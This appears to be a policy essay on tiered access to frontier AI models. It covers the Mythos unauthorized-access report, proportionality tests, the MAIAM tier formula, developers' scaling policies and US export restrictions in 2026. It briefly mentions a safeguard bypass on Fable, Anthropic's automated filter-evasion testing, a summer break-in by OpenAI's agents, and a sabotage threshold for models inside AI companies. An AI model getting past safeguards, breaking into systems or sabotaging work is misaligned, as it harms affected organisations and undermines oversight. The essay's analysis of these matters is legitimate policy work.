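On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the restricted model. They had gained access on the day Anthropic announced it would release Mythos to a limited number of companies. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access had gone any further. Someone working for a contractor appears to have been involved.

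Stricter customer vetting wouldn't have prevented this, because the users apparently never applied for access. Outsiders can get in through any contractor with access, so a developer has to hold its own suppliers to account as well. The group also gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, so nobody had yet cut off its access.

Developers have also disclosed many fraudulent accounts on their ordinary services. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The same month, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to romance scams and influence operations. Some of their users had posed as law firms or American officials (Insurance Journal, *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, 2026).

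Both disclosures show how weak a ban is on its own, though neither shows that anyone had fooled the identity checks for a restricted tier, since most people can open an ordinary account without an identity check. A scammer who loses an account can open another with a new email address. A new passport is harder to get, so identity checks make a ban harder to evade, but how much harder depends on the price of a stolen identity.

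### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Accountability can also encourage people to hide their mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

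The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976 and still handles them. Its staff remove identifying details, look for hazards and warn the industry. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within 10 days and has a clean recent record, the FAA generally won't penalise her, although it can still find that she broke a rule. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

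Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a comparable scheme in the rules for its access programme. If a tester gives her AI agent vague instructions, it might move from her client's server to someone else's. Other customers could learn from her mistake. But OpenAI makes users agree not to carry out dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization", so she may keep quiet for fear of admitting to a violation that could end her access.

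In 2024 MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began a scheme through which organisations share anonymised reports of AI incidents. MITRE can't promise that a customer who reports an incident will keep its access to a developer's models. Developers could make that promise themselves to customers who promptly report honest mistakes, and let an independent body receive the reports. This would be most useful for near misses that leave no victim to complain. When the customer holds the only copy of the data, the developer may have no other way to learn the details.

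## Proportionality and its place in developers' risk policies

Identity checks, stored records and reviews place some burden on honest users. Developers and regulators usually defend that burden as proportionate, but the word has two meanings, and an access rule may meet only one of them.

In risk management, safeguards are proportionate if they grow with the danger. The European drone rules work this way. Toh and Jain base their access scheme on the same idea, that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to cause harm. Anthropic (2026) seems to use the word in this sense when it calls for AI risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

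In European and human-rights law, proportionality protects the person whom a rule restricts. A government that limits someone's rights must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. A court then usually considers the restriction in three steps:

- suitability, or whether the restriction helps to achieve the aim
- necessity, or whether a milder restriction would achieve it equally well
- balance, or whether the benefit justifies the burden on the people affected.

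A case about a pharmacy licence helped shape this test. In the 1950s Bavaria refused to let a qualified pharmacist open a shop because it thought the town already had enough pharmacies. Germany's constitutional court overturned the refusal in 1958. It held that a government may require the right training if this protects an important public interest, but that a condition applicants can't meet by their own efforts, such as a limit on the number of pharmacies, needs a much stronger reason.

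By that standard, an exam for AI users would be easier to justify than the way Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, because an applicant can study for an exam but can't make 100 million people depend on her code. Anthropic didn't have to meet this standard, because the legal test mainly binds governments. The test would matter more if regulators took over the tiers, as Toh and Jain want. Since 2020, European Union (EU) governments have also had to assess proportionality before they introduce new restrictions on entering a profession.

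The end of the American clozapine programme shows how the two meanings of proportionality differ. The drug was as dangerous as before, so the programme would have continued if safeguards depended only on the level of danger. But doctors now seemed to do the blood tests voluntarily, so the restriction was arguably no longer necessary.

### Government identification for penetration testing

Suppose a European government requires AI companies to check official photo identification before their models help anyone with penetration testing. This rule is proportionate in the risk-management sense because it requires identification for a riskier use but not for requests such as recipes or translations.

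It also passes the suitability step, because a measure only has to contribute to its aim and identity checks make bans harder to evade.

The rule is harder to justify as necessary. Much penetration testing consists of people checking their own machines. An AI company could ask such a user to prove that she controls a server by placing a code on it, as companies that issue website security certificates already do. This would test whether she may attack the machine, which a passport can't establish, since an intruder can have a valid passport too. For someone who only wants to scan her own server, this milder measure works at least as well as an identity check.

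Proof of control is less useful when the model writes an exploit that works on every unpatched copy of a program, because the user could try it on her own server and then on a hospital's. Identification may be necessary here, though the AI company might not have to keep a copy of the user's identity document. A separate checker could inspect the document and tell the company only that the applicant is a real person whom the company hasn't banned before.

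The balance step considers the people whom identity checks would burden. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Some security researchers investigate their own governments and have good reason to avoid leaving a record. Copies of documents can also leak. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had broken into a supplier and might have seen identity photos of about 70,000 users.

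The rule therefore probably fails the legal test, because it covers work for which a milder check would be enough. A court might disagree, since courts often give governments some leeway on crime. A narrower rule, limited to attack code that users could use against other people's systems, would be more likely to pass. Developers' own programmes have the same weakness if they require the same evidence for every task in a tier.

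### Promoting, managing or denying access

Risk-based access needs a way to turn an estimate of danger into a decision about users. *Asymmetry by Design*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives developers three approaches to security capabilities:

- "promote access" for lower-risk capabilities, through open release and active efforts to get defenders to use them
- "manage access" for medium-risk capabilities, through controlled distribution that favours certain defenders
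- "deny by default" for the highest-risk capabilities, which only a few selected defenders receive.

To choose between them, a developer first rates the model's hacking ability from 0 to 6. Level 1 corresponds to a technical person with little security knowledge, level 4 to an expert and level 6 to a well-resourced state. The model's level is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one kind of work and 5 in another is level 5. The developer then considers how much depends on each defender and how mature the defender is, meaning how well and how securely it could use the model.

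A managed scheme might give a maker of operating systems almost unrestricted use of the model. A start-up or an independent researcher might get working demonstrations of flaws, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Under the strictest approach, a government might keep the model to itself and use it to run simulated attacks for other organisations, which would learn their weaknesses without having access to the model.

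Even the strictest approach has to give some defenders an advantage. Refusing everyone also carries a risk, because attackers may steal or build a similar model, and defenders without access would then be unprepared. The scheme therefore includes some of the weighing that the legal test requires, which a scale of danger alone would leave out.

A rule that demands more maturity as models improve would exclude many of the organisations that most need help, such as water companies, schools and hospitals, which are attractive targets but often have weak security. The think tank recognises this and suggests helping them through their software suppliers and security contractors. That is sensible where such a supplier exists, but a small town's water company may not have one. Expertise counts as part of maturity, but it means that the organisation has a capable security team, not that any individual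 has passed an exam.

### Working a system through MAIAM

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) covers all AI systems, not just security tools. Tier 1, AI for Learning, offers deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, is for researchers, developers and businesses, who face more registration, identity checks and monitoring as the systems become more capable. Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is for vetted organisations with a legitimate need, and the developer records everything they do with these systems.

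Toh and Jain assign a tier with a short formula:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A system's tier (T) is the highest of its four ratings, which cover capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes in its field (D), and declared use and safety record (S).

For example, a programming tutor's results on tests of dangerous abilities put it in tier 2. It uses tools one step at a time, after the student agrees, which is level 1 on MAIAM's autonomy scale of 0 to 4 and probably suits tier 1. The other two ratings are also 1, because teaching programming is low-risk and the company offers the tutor for education and has a good safety record. The tutor's tier is the highest of the four ratings, max(2, 1, 1, 1) = 2.

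The company then lets the same model work overnight on customers' servers, with authority to change them. That is autonomy level 3, which pushes a system towards tier 3, and MAIAM also puts anything offered for autonomous operation in tier 3. The result is now max(2, 3, 1, 3) = 3, although the model's weights haven't changed. Unless the company separates the two products, students who already use the tutor will need the backing of a vetted organisation.

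A further formula limits how widely people may use the system. Toh and Jain measure breadth of access, X, from 0, where nobody has access, to 1, where anyone can download the system anonymously. The limit, B, is the largest X that keeps the expected risk at or below a maximum set by the regulator:

B = max{X : R ≤ R_max}

Here R is the risk, which rises with capability, autonomy and the stakes, and falls as the developer keeps more control. Control decreases with wider access and increases with a better safety record. Toh and Jain specify these directions but give no numbers, so any example needs invented ones.

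Let H be the combined danger from capability, autonomy and field, and let S now be a safety score between 0 and 1. Suppose the developer's control is S × (1 − X), the risk is H × (1 − control), and the regulator's maximum is 2.

| System | Danger (H) | Safety score (S) | Widest permitted access (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tutor | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Overnight agent | 5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Overnight agent with better safeguards | 5 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
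| A much more dangerous agent | 10 | 0.8 | 0 |

For the tutor at its limit, control is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the risk is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, which is the maximum. Doubling the danger cuts the permitted access by two-thirds, though better safeguards restore a little of it.

In practice, access of 0.25 could mean a small group with light checks or a large group with strict ones, and a court applying the legal test would treat those very differently. A court might like that the formula allows the widest access compatible with the risk limit, but the formula has no term for benefits. Two equally risky tools get the same access even if one helps doctors and the other writes advertisements, unless the regulator allows for the difference when it sets the maximum.

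The formula has no term for the user's skill either. MAIAM grades systems and their purposes, then requires identification from users or evidence of need and responsibility from organisations, but it does not require an exam. A mediocre programmer at a vetted company could therefore get access to tier 3 when a brilliant one working alone could not.

Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. They think developers could assign them quickly but without verification, and that laws would have authority but be slow and coarse. They also concede that the science of testing models is young and that restricting frontier systems concentrates power.

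### Anthropic's promise and its trusted users

Developers already have policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that policy matched levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels, and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

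Anthropic added an exception for trusted users to its risk policy in October 2024. Models offered to the general public under the third safety level still had to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic would rely on access controls and monitoring instead. It also described a planned system of tiered access, in which it would judge partners on their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use. This vetting would make up for the safeguards that Anthropic relaxed.

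The plan's two criteria were accountability and need, not expertise. The company's security programme, which began about a year and a half later, relies on much the same criteria today.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the standard it recommends for the industry if it would be doing so alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

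Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet match them. It reserves the right to pause for other reasons.

Four kinds of capability or use now call for stronger protection:

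- help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage
- replacement of the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind
- enough access and autonomy for a model to sabotage important work, especially inside AI companies
- automation of AI research to the point where models could replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or where AI progress doubles in speed and seems likely to accelerate further.

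Anthropic's risk thresholds depend heavily on the attacker's expertise. A model crosses one threshold if it can raise a science graduate to the level of a weapons maker, and another if it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Both thresholds concern uplift. None of the thresholds calls for giving users more access because they have more expertise.

For known chemical and biological weapons, the planned protections still include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards", so a vetted vaccine laboratory could get answers that the filters would otherwise block.

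Version 3.4 of Anthropic's main risk policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, the area where the company's access tiers are most detailed. Anthropic says it addresses other risks through separate policies, and its regular Risk Reports may cover further threats. But a penetration tester can't learn from the main policy what level of hacking ability led the company to restrict Mythos.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint four of the seven directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model past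 the AI-research threshold and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models to society justify the risks. This resembles the balance step of the legal test, but the test would also require Anthropic to consider whether turning a researcher away burdens her more than is necessary for everyone else's safety.

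The policy's flexibility doesn't always lead to looser rules. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The second version, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model can reach a High or Critical level. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them while it develops a Critical one.

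In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT‑6 Cyber Critical in November 2026 and still released it to selected customers. A Critical rating therefore does not prohibit release, and tiered access can be part of the response to it.

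The framework lists "trust-based access" as one possible safeguard against malicious users, alongside models that resist manipulation and monitoring that catches misuse. To rely on trust-based access, OpenAI must be able to argue that the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm. Because this standard concerns their intentions and security, a skilled team could fail to meet it.

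OpenAI's policy, like Anthropic's, considers the attacker's expertise. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, and it can reach the Critical level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

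Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after a break-in by its agents that summer, so the 2025 definitions may not last.

### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, early-warning tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a misuse level, the developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a company governance body must approve it before general release. The framework focuses on general release and sets no qualifications for individual users.

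The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose this risk. Signatories set their own risk tiers, decide whether a model's risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office, which can enforce the Act.

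The code lists staged access as an example of a possible safeguard. A developer might first offer a model only to vetted users through an API, widen access as monitoring shows how people use it, or hold back the weights at first. The code doesn't define a vetted user, so a company could check users' identity, their qualifications, or neither. It also calls for risk assessment and mitigation in proportion to the systemic risk. This is the risk-management meaning of proportionality, even though the code comes from the region where the legal meaning is strongest.

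| Policy | What triggers more protection | Who judges | Where expertise appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Reaching one of four thresholds of capability or use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust | In the descriptions of attackers |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A High or Critical rating | Leadership, advised by an internal group | In the descriptions of attackers |
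| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Reaching a Critical Capability Level | A company governance body | No qualification for users |
| EU code of practice | A risk tier that the developer defines | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | Left to the developer, which decides whom to vet |

None of the policies in the table requires anything like a pilot's exam. They assess models, and where they allow some people more access, that access is based on trust. The main decision-makers are also inside the companies, although the AI Office can challenge a signatory's decision.

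### How outsiders rate the policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' policies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps were feasible to close.

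Two of the weaknesses matter for proportionality. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. In MAIAM's terms, the companies had no clear R_max. An outsider can't tell whether a restriction fits a risk if the company hasn't said how much risk is too much.

Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Some measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

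A company with a low score may still be careful, because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. They also credited the presence of a commitment more than its quality. The scoring involved judgement, and the researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger risk management. One of them had helped to write the framework their benchmark came from. Anthropic's score of 34% applies to a policy it has since rewritten.

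Some of these policies now have legal weight. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but may also lead them to write vaguer ones.

### The case for flexible rules

Anthropic argues for flexibility partly on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to write good fixed rules. It found it "overly rigid" to list the controls for future models in advance, so it now asks what argument a developer would have to make about the danger. Its own changes partly support this. Between February and July 2026 it revised the threshold for automated AI research twice and admitted the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". A company bound to its first wording might have spent months defending a definition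 it no longer believed in.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a personal defence of the rewrite, adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. On this view, people who thought the company couldn't back out of its commitments had misread the policy.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise. But he argues that Anthropic still broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a follow-up, he describes the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

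Both sides are partly right. A developer's right to revise a promise is worth stating, but a promise that lapses when competitors behave badly offers little protection when people would most want it. Anthropic does make it easy for outsiders to notice when a standard changes, which Stelling and colleagues found hard to do with some other companies. Its policy has a change log, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on recent revisions.

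Public goals can also produce results without being binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters. The goal was to match everything participants in its bug bounty programme could find, and Anthropic declared it met in October, almost three months early. The company judged the result itself, but it had published the goal and the deadline in February.

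The pressures on that judgement changed when Anthropic listed its shares in November. Legal experts told NPR that a public company may find it harder to delay a risky model if the delay would hurt its share price (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust that is supposed to protect the company's mission. Anthropic warned investors that it could not be sure "that we will correctly identify which capabilities require restriction".

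A company's safeguards can be too weak or too strict for the risk, but the policies are built mainly to prevent weak ones. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at least as strong over time. This is reasonable while attackers are improving, but version 3.4 of its policy sets no threshold for deciding that a safeguard has become unnecessary and should be removed. An AI developer could review each access rule on a set date, much as the FDA eventually reviewed the clozapine programme, and publish how much legitimate work the rule had blocked.

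## Who should decide which users qualify

A company that reviews its own access rules is still judging its own customers. A government or a professional or standards body could decide who qualifies instead, or everyone could get the same access, so that nobody has to decide.

| Decider | Strongest case | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model, sees how people use it and can change access within hours | Chooses among customers who compete with one another, and sometimes with the developer |
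| Government | Has secret intelligence about threats and answers to voters and courts | Can act for political reasons without explaining itself |
| Professional or standards body | Understands the work, sells no models and could serve every developer | Members may keep out competitors |
| Nobody | Leaves no gatekeeper for anyone to lobby or bribe | Attackers get the capability on the same day as defenders |

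### Developers as kingmakers

A developer can tighten a filter or close an account on the day it finds a problem, and it has test results and usage records that outsiders lack. It can also rewrite its rules quickly, as Anthropic did between April and October 2026.

But the developer also decides which of several rival companies gets a better tool. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Axios adds that selective access suits the developers, who can earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

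Suppose two firms scan banks' software for flaws, and one gets access to Mythos in April while the other waits until October. For six months the first firm can find flaws that its rival misses, and the rival may permanently lose some clients, even if the developer didn't intend to favor either firm.

There is no good evidence that either company has chosen members to favour its business partners, but either could. The 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing included Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic. Both would be on any sensible list because their software runs much of the internet, and outsiders can't tell whether the investments mattered without knowing whom Anthropic turned down. Anthropic has also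 sold its own security product since August, so some companies that ask it for Mythos are its competitors.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how many defenders to admit. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI opened its programme to vetted government offices, from federal agencies down to towns. Anthropic kept Mythos within its small consortium, arguing that a slower approach was needed to restrain an arms race with hackers. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools" (Gold, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). She also said defence should not be only for the 50 biggest companies.

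OpenAI still did the vetting itself when it admitted more people. Baker told Gold that the company would take some guidance from the White House. Within months the White House was helping to pick OpenAI's customers, which OpenAI didn't like.

### What the US government did in June 2026

The government's role began on 2 June with the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It made the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, responsible for deciding, using a classified test, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The government would help select those partners.

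The order expressly did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models. It also left "trusted partners" undefined, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5 to its approved partners. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

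On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and included foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. On the same day OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved each customer individually.

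Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June after a review. Sol's restricted release lasted about two weeks.

### Reasons for the restrictions

Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. It cited two legal powers, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* sets out. One covers new technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export.

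The immediate cause seems to have been a report from another American company, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government never raised this concern.

Officials had been worried since the spring, partly because of Anthropic's own warnings. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said Amodei had come to Washington in April and basically announced that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks thought there was "some truth to it".

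Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger, arguing that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including GPT‑5.5, could find without any trick. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis. Anthropic and Stamos both have commercial interests in the matter. Still, if the government had no better evidence than this, it could have taken the much milder measure of asking Anthropic to block the trick used in the demonstration.

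The government may have had information it could not make public. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that developers design their access programmes without seeing the whole threat, while the government has classified intelligence and knows which systems its own work depends on. This is the best reason to give the government a say in who qualifies. But the secrecy also makes its decisions hard to check, since officials can always claim to have secret evidence.

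Nationality was also a poor way to sort users, because it isn't evidence of skill, accountability or legitimate need. The rule shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic, some of whom may have helped build the model, but would have let in an American criminal. To apply it more narrowly, Anthropic would have had to ask hundreds of millions of people for proof of citizenship.

OpenAI accepted the government's request for a limited release of Sol as a temporary step. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing who got the newest model without a law, a process or any oversight.

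Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Hoefer explains that the process matters even if each decision is defensible, because case-by-case decisions become precedents. These can harden into a system of rules that nobody outside government has had a chance to comment on.

### The rules since June

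The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

Critics on both sides of American politics say the arrangement is effectively licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done*, from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar view in June 2026, citing the treatment of Fable and Sol. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a statute. The Commerce letter did cite statutes, which may be why it worked so quickly.

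Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the government's secrecy. It compares frontier models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, when nobody yet knew how to make flying safe. On this view, there is no adequate safety test for the government to hide, and it is giving itself a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That may justify secrecy about what the NSA finds, but it doesn't explain why a hospital can't learn how to become a trusted partner.

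On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The promised controls concern how models behave, so the accord leaves open who may use them. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

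### A professional body and the North Carolina dentists

A body of security professionals would avoid some of these problems because it wouldn't sell models or change with each election. Its members could recognize a competent penetration test. If several developers accepted its decisions, a firm could apply once instead of separately to each developer, and a firm expelled for misconduct couldn't simply move to another developer. Anthropic already relies on outside bodies to a small extent when it accepts certificates such as the OSCP as evidence.

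The danger is that a profession's existing members decide who may compete with them. North Carolina's dental board is the best-known American example. By law, six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by the state's other dentists. In the early 2000s, people without dental licences began whitening teeth in shopping malls and salons for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices rather than harm to customers.

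The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. It also urged mall operators to evict the whiteners. The whiteners largely left the market, although no court had decided that whitening teeth counted as dentistry.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused North Carolina's dental board of illegally excluding competitors. The board replied that it was a state agency and therefore immune. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates can claim immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The dissenting justices thought that a state agency was immune whoever sat on it, and warned that courts would struggle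 to decide when practitioners controlled a board.

A licensing body for AI users could go wrong in the same way. If the largest penetration-testing firms ran it, they might require five years in business and ten certified staff, and could defend each condition as a safety measure. A two-year-old firm with eight testers would fail even if it were careful. A private body couldn't claim immunity from competition law as the dental board did, but a competition case takes years, and a small firm might close in the meantime.

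The obvious safeguard is to let practitioners advise on the standard but give most of the votes to people who don't compete with the applicants, such as customers, hospital security staff and academics. A body that depends on fees from AI companies may also hesitate to overrule them. Even an independent body's standard might not make anyone safer, since the evidence for much occupational licensing is weak.

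A professional body would know less about the model than its developer does, so it might certify a firm's skill and conduct and leave the developer to decide which abilities are too dangerous for any customer.

### The case for equal access

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, makes the broadest argument against gatekeepers in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He claims that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is incapable of harm, so a regulator who demands a guarantee of safety has to keep the full model from the public and offer a limited service instead. The few people with full access then have an enormous advantage, including in building the next model.

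Some people who are denied access to a capable model will steal it or bribe someone, some will pay to train their own, and some will seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control it. Howard fears that a board with the power to license frontier models could become the most powerful group in the world. He would rather spread the capability widely, because most people are not malicious and many more experts could then work on defence.

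Howard wrote in 2023 about licences to develop models, so his argument only partly applies to access tiers. A penetration tester with Red Team Access can't copy or retrain Mythos, but Anthropic can, and access tiers don't change that difference. Howard's warning about gatekeepers applies to the developer at least as much as to a government board.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, similarly argues that equal access to a model favours defenders over attackers in security. If a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank can scan its own source code, which the attacker normally can't see, and can close a flaw permanently. The institute also expects that if officials or large companies decide who gets access, firms with lobbyists and lawyers will benefit and money will be drawn away from research.

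The example works best for a bank with a good security team. A hospital may have to wait for its supplier to write a fix, test it and then find a time to restart machines that patients depend on. Suppose an attacker needs two weeks with the model to find and exploit a flaw, and the hospital needs ten weeks to find and fix it. If both get the model on the same day, the hospital is exposed for eight weeks. An eight-week head start would close that gap, but only if the hospital or its supplier got early access.

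The case for equal access is also weaker in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a bank's software. The harm done by one successful attacker could outweigh a great deal of good work by everyone else.

R Street Institute wants the market to determine access, which would not make it equal. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. A rural hospital that no longer had to pass a security check might still be unable to pay the bill. (Access could also be equal if nobody had it, which would satisfy the principle but help no defenders.)

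### Countries and small organisations left out

The first access programmes were mainly American. In early June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described Glasswing's named partners as mostly American technology companies and banks. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos, and the European Union had received an offer after talks, but most other governments and central banks had no access. Anthropic was then adding members from other countries, but most countries were still left out.

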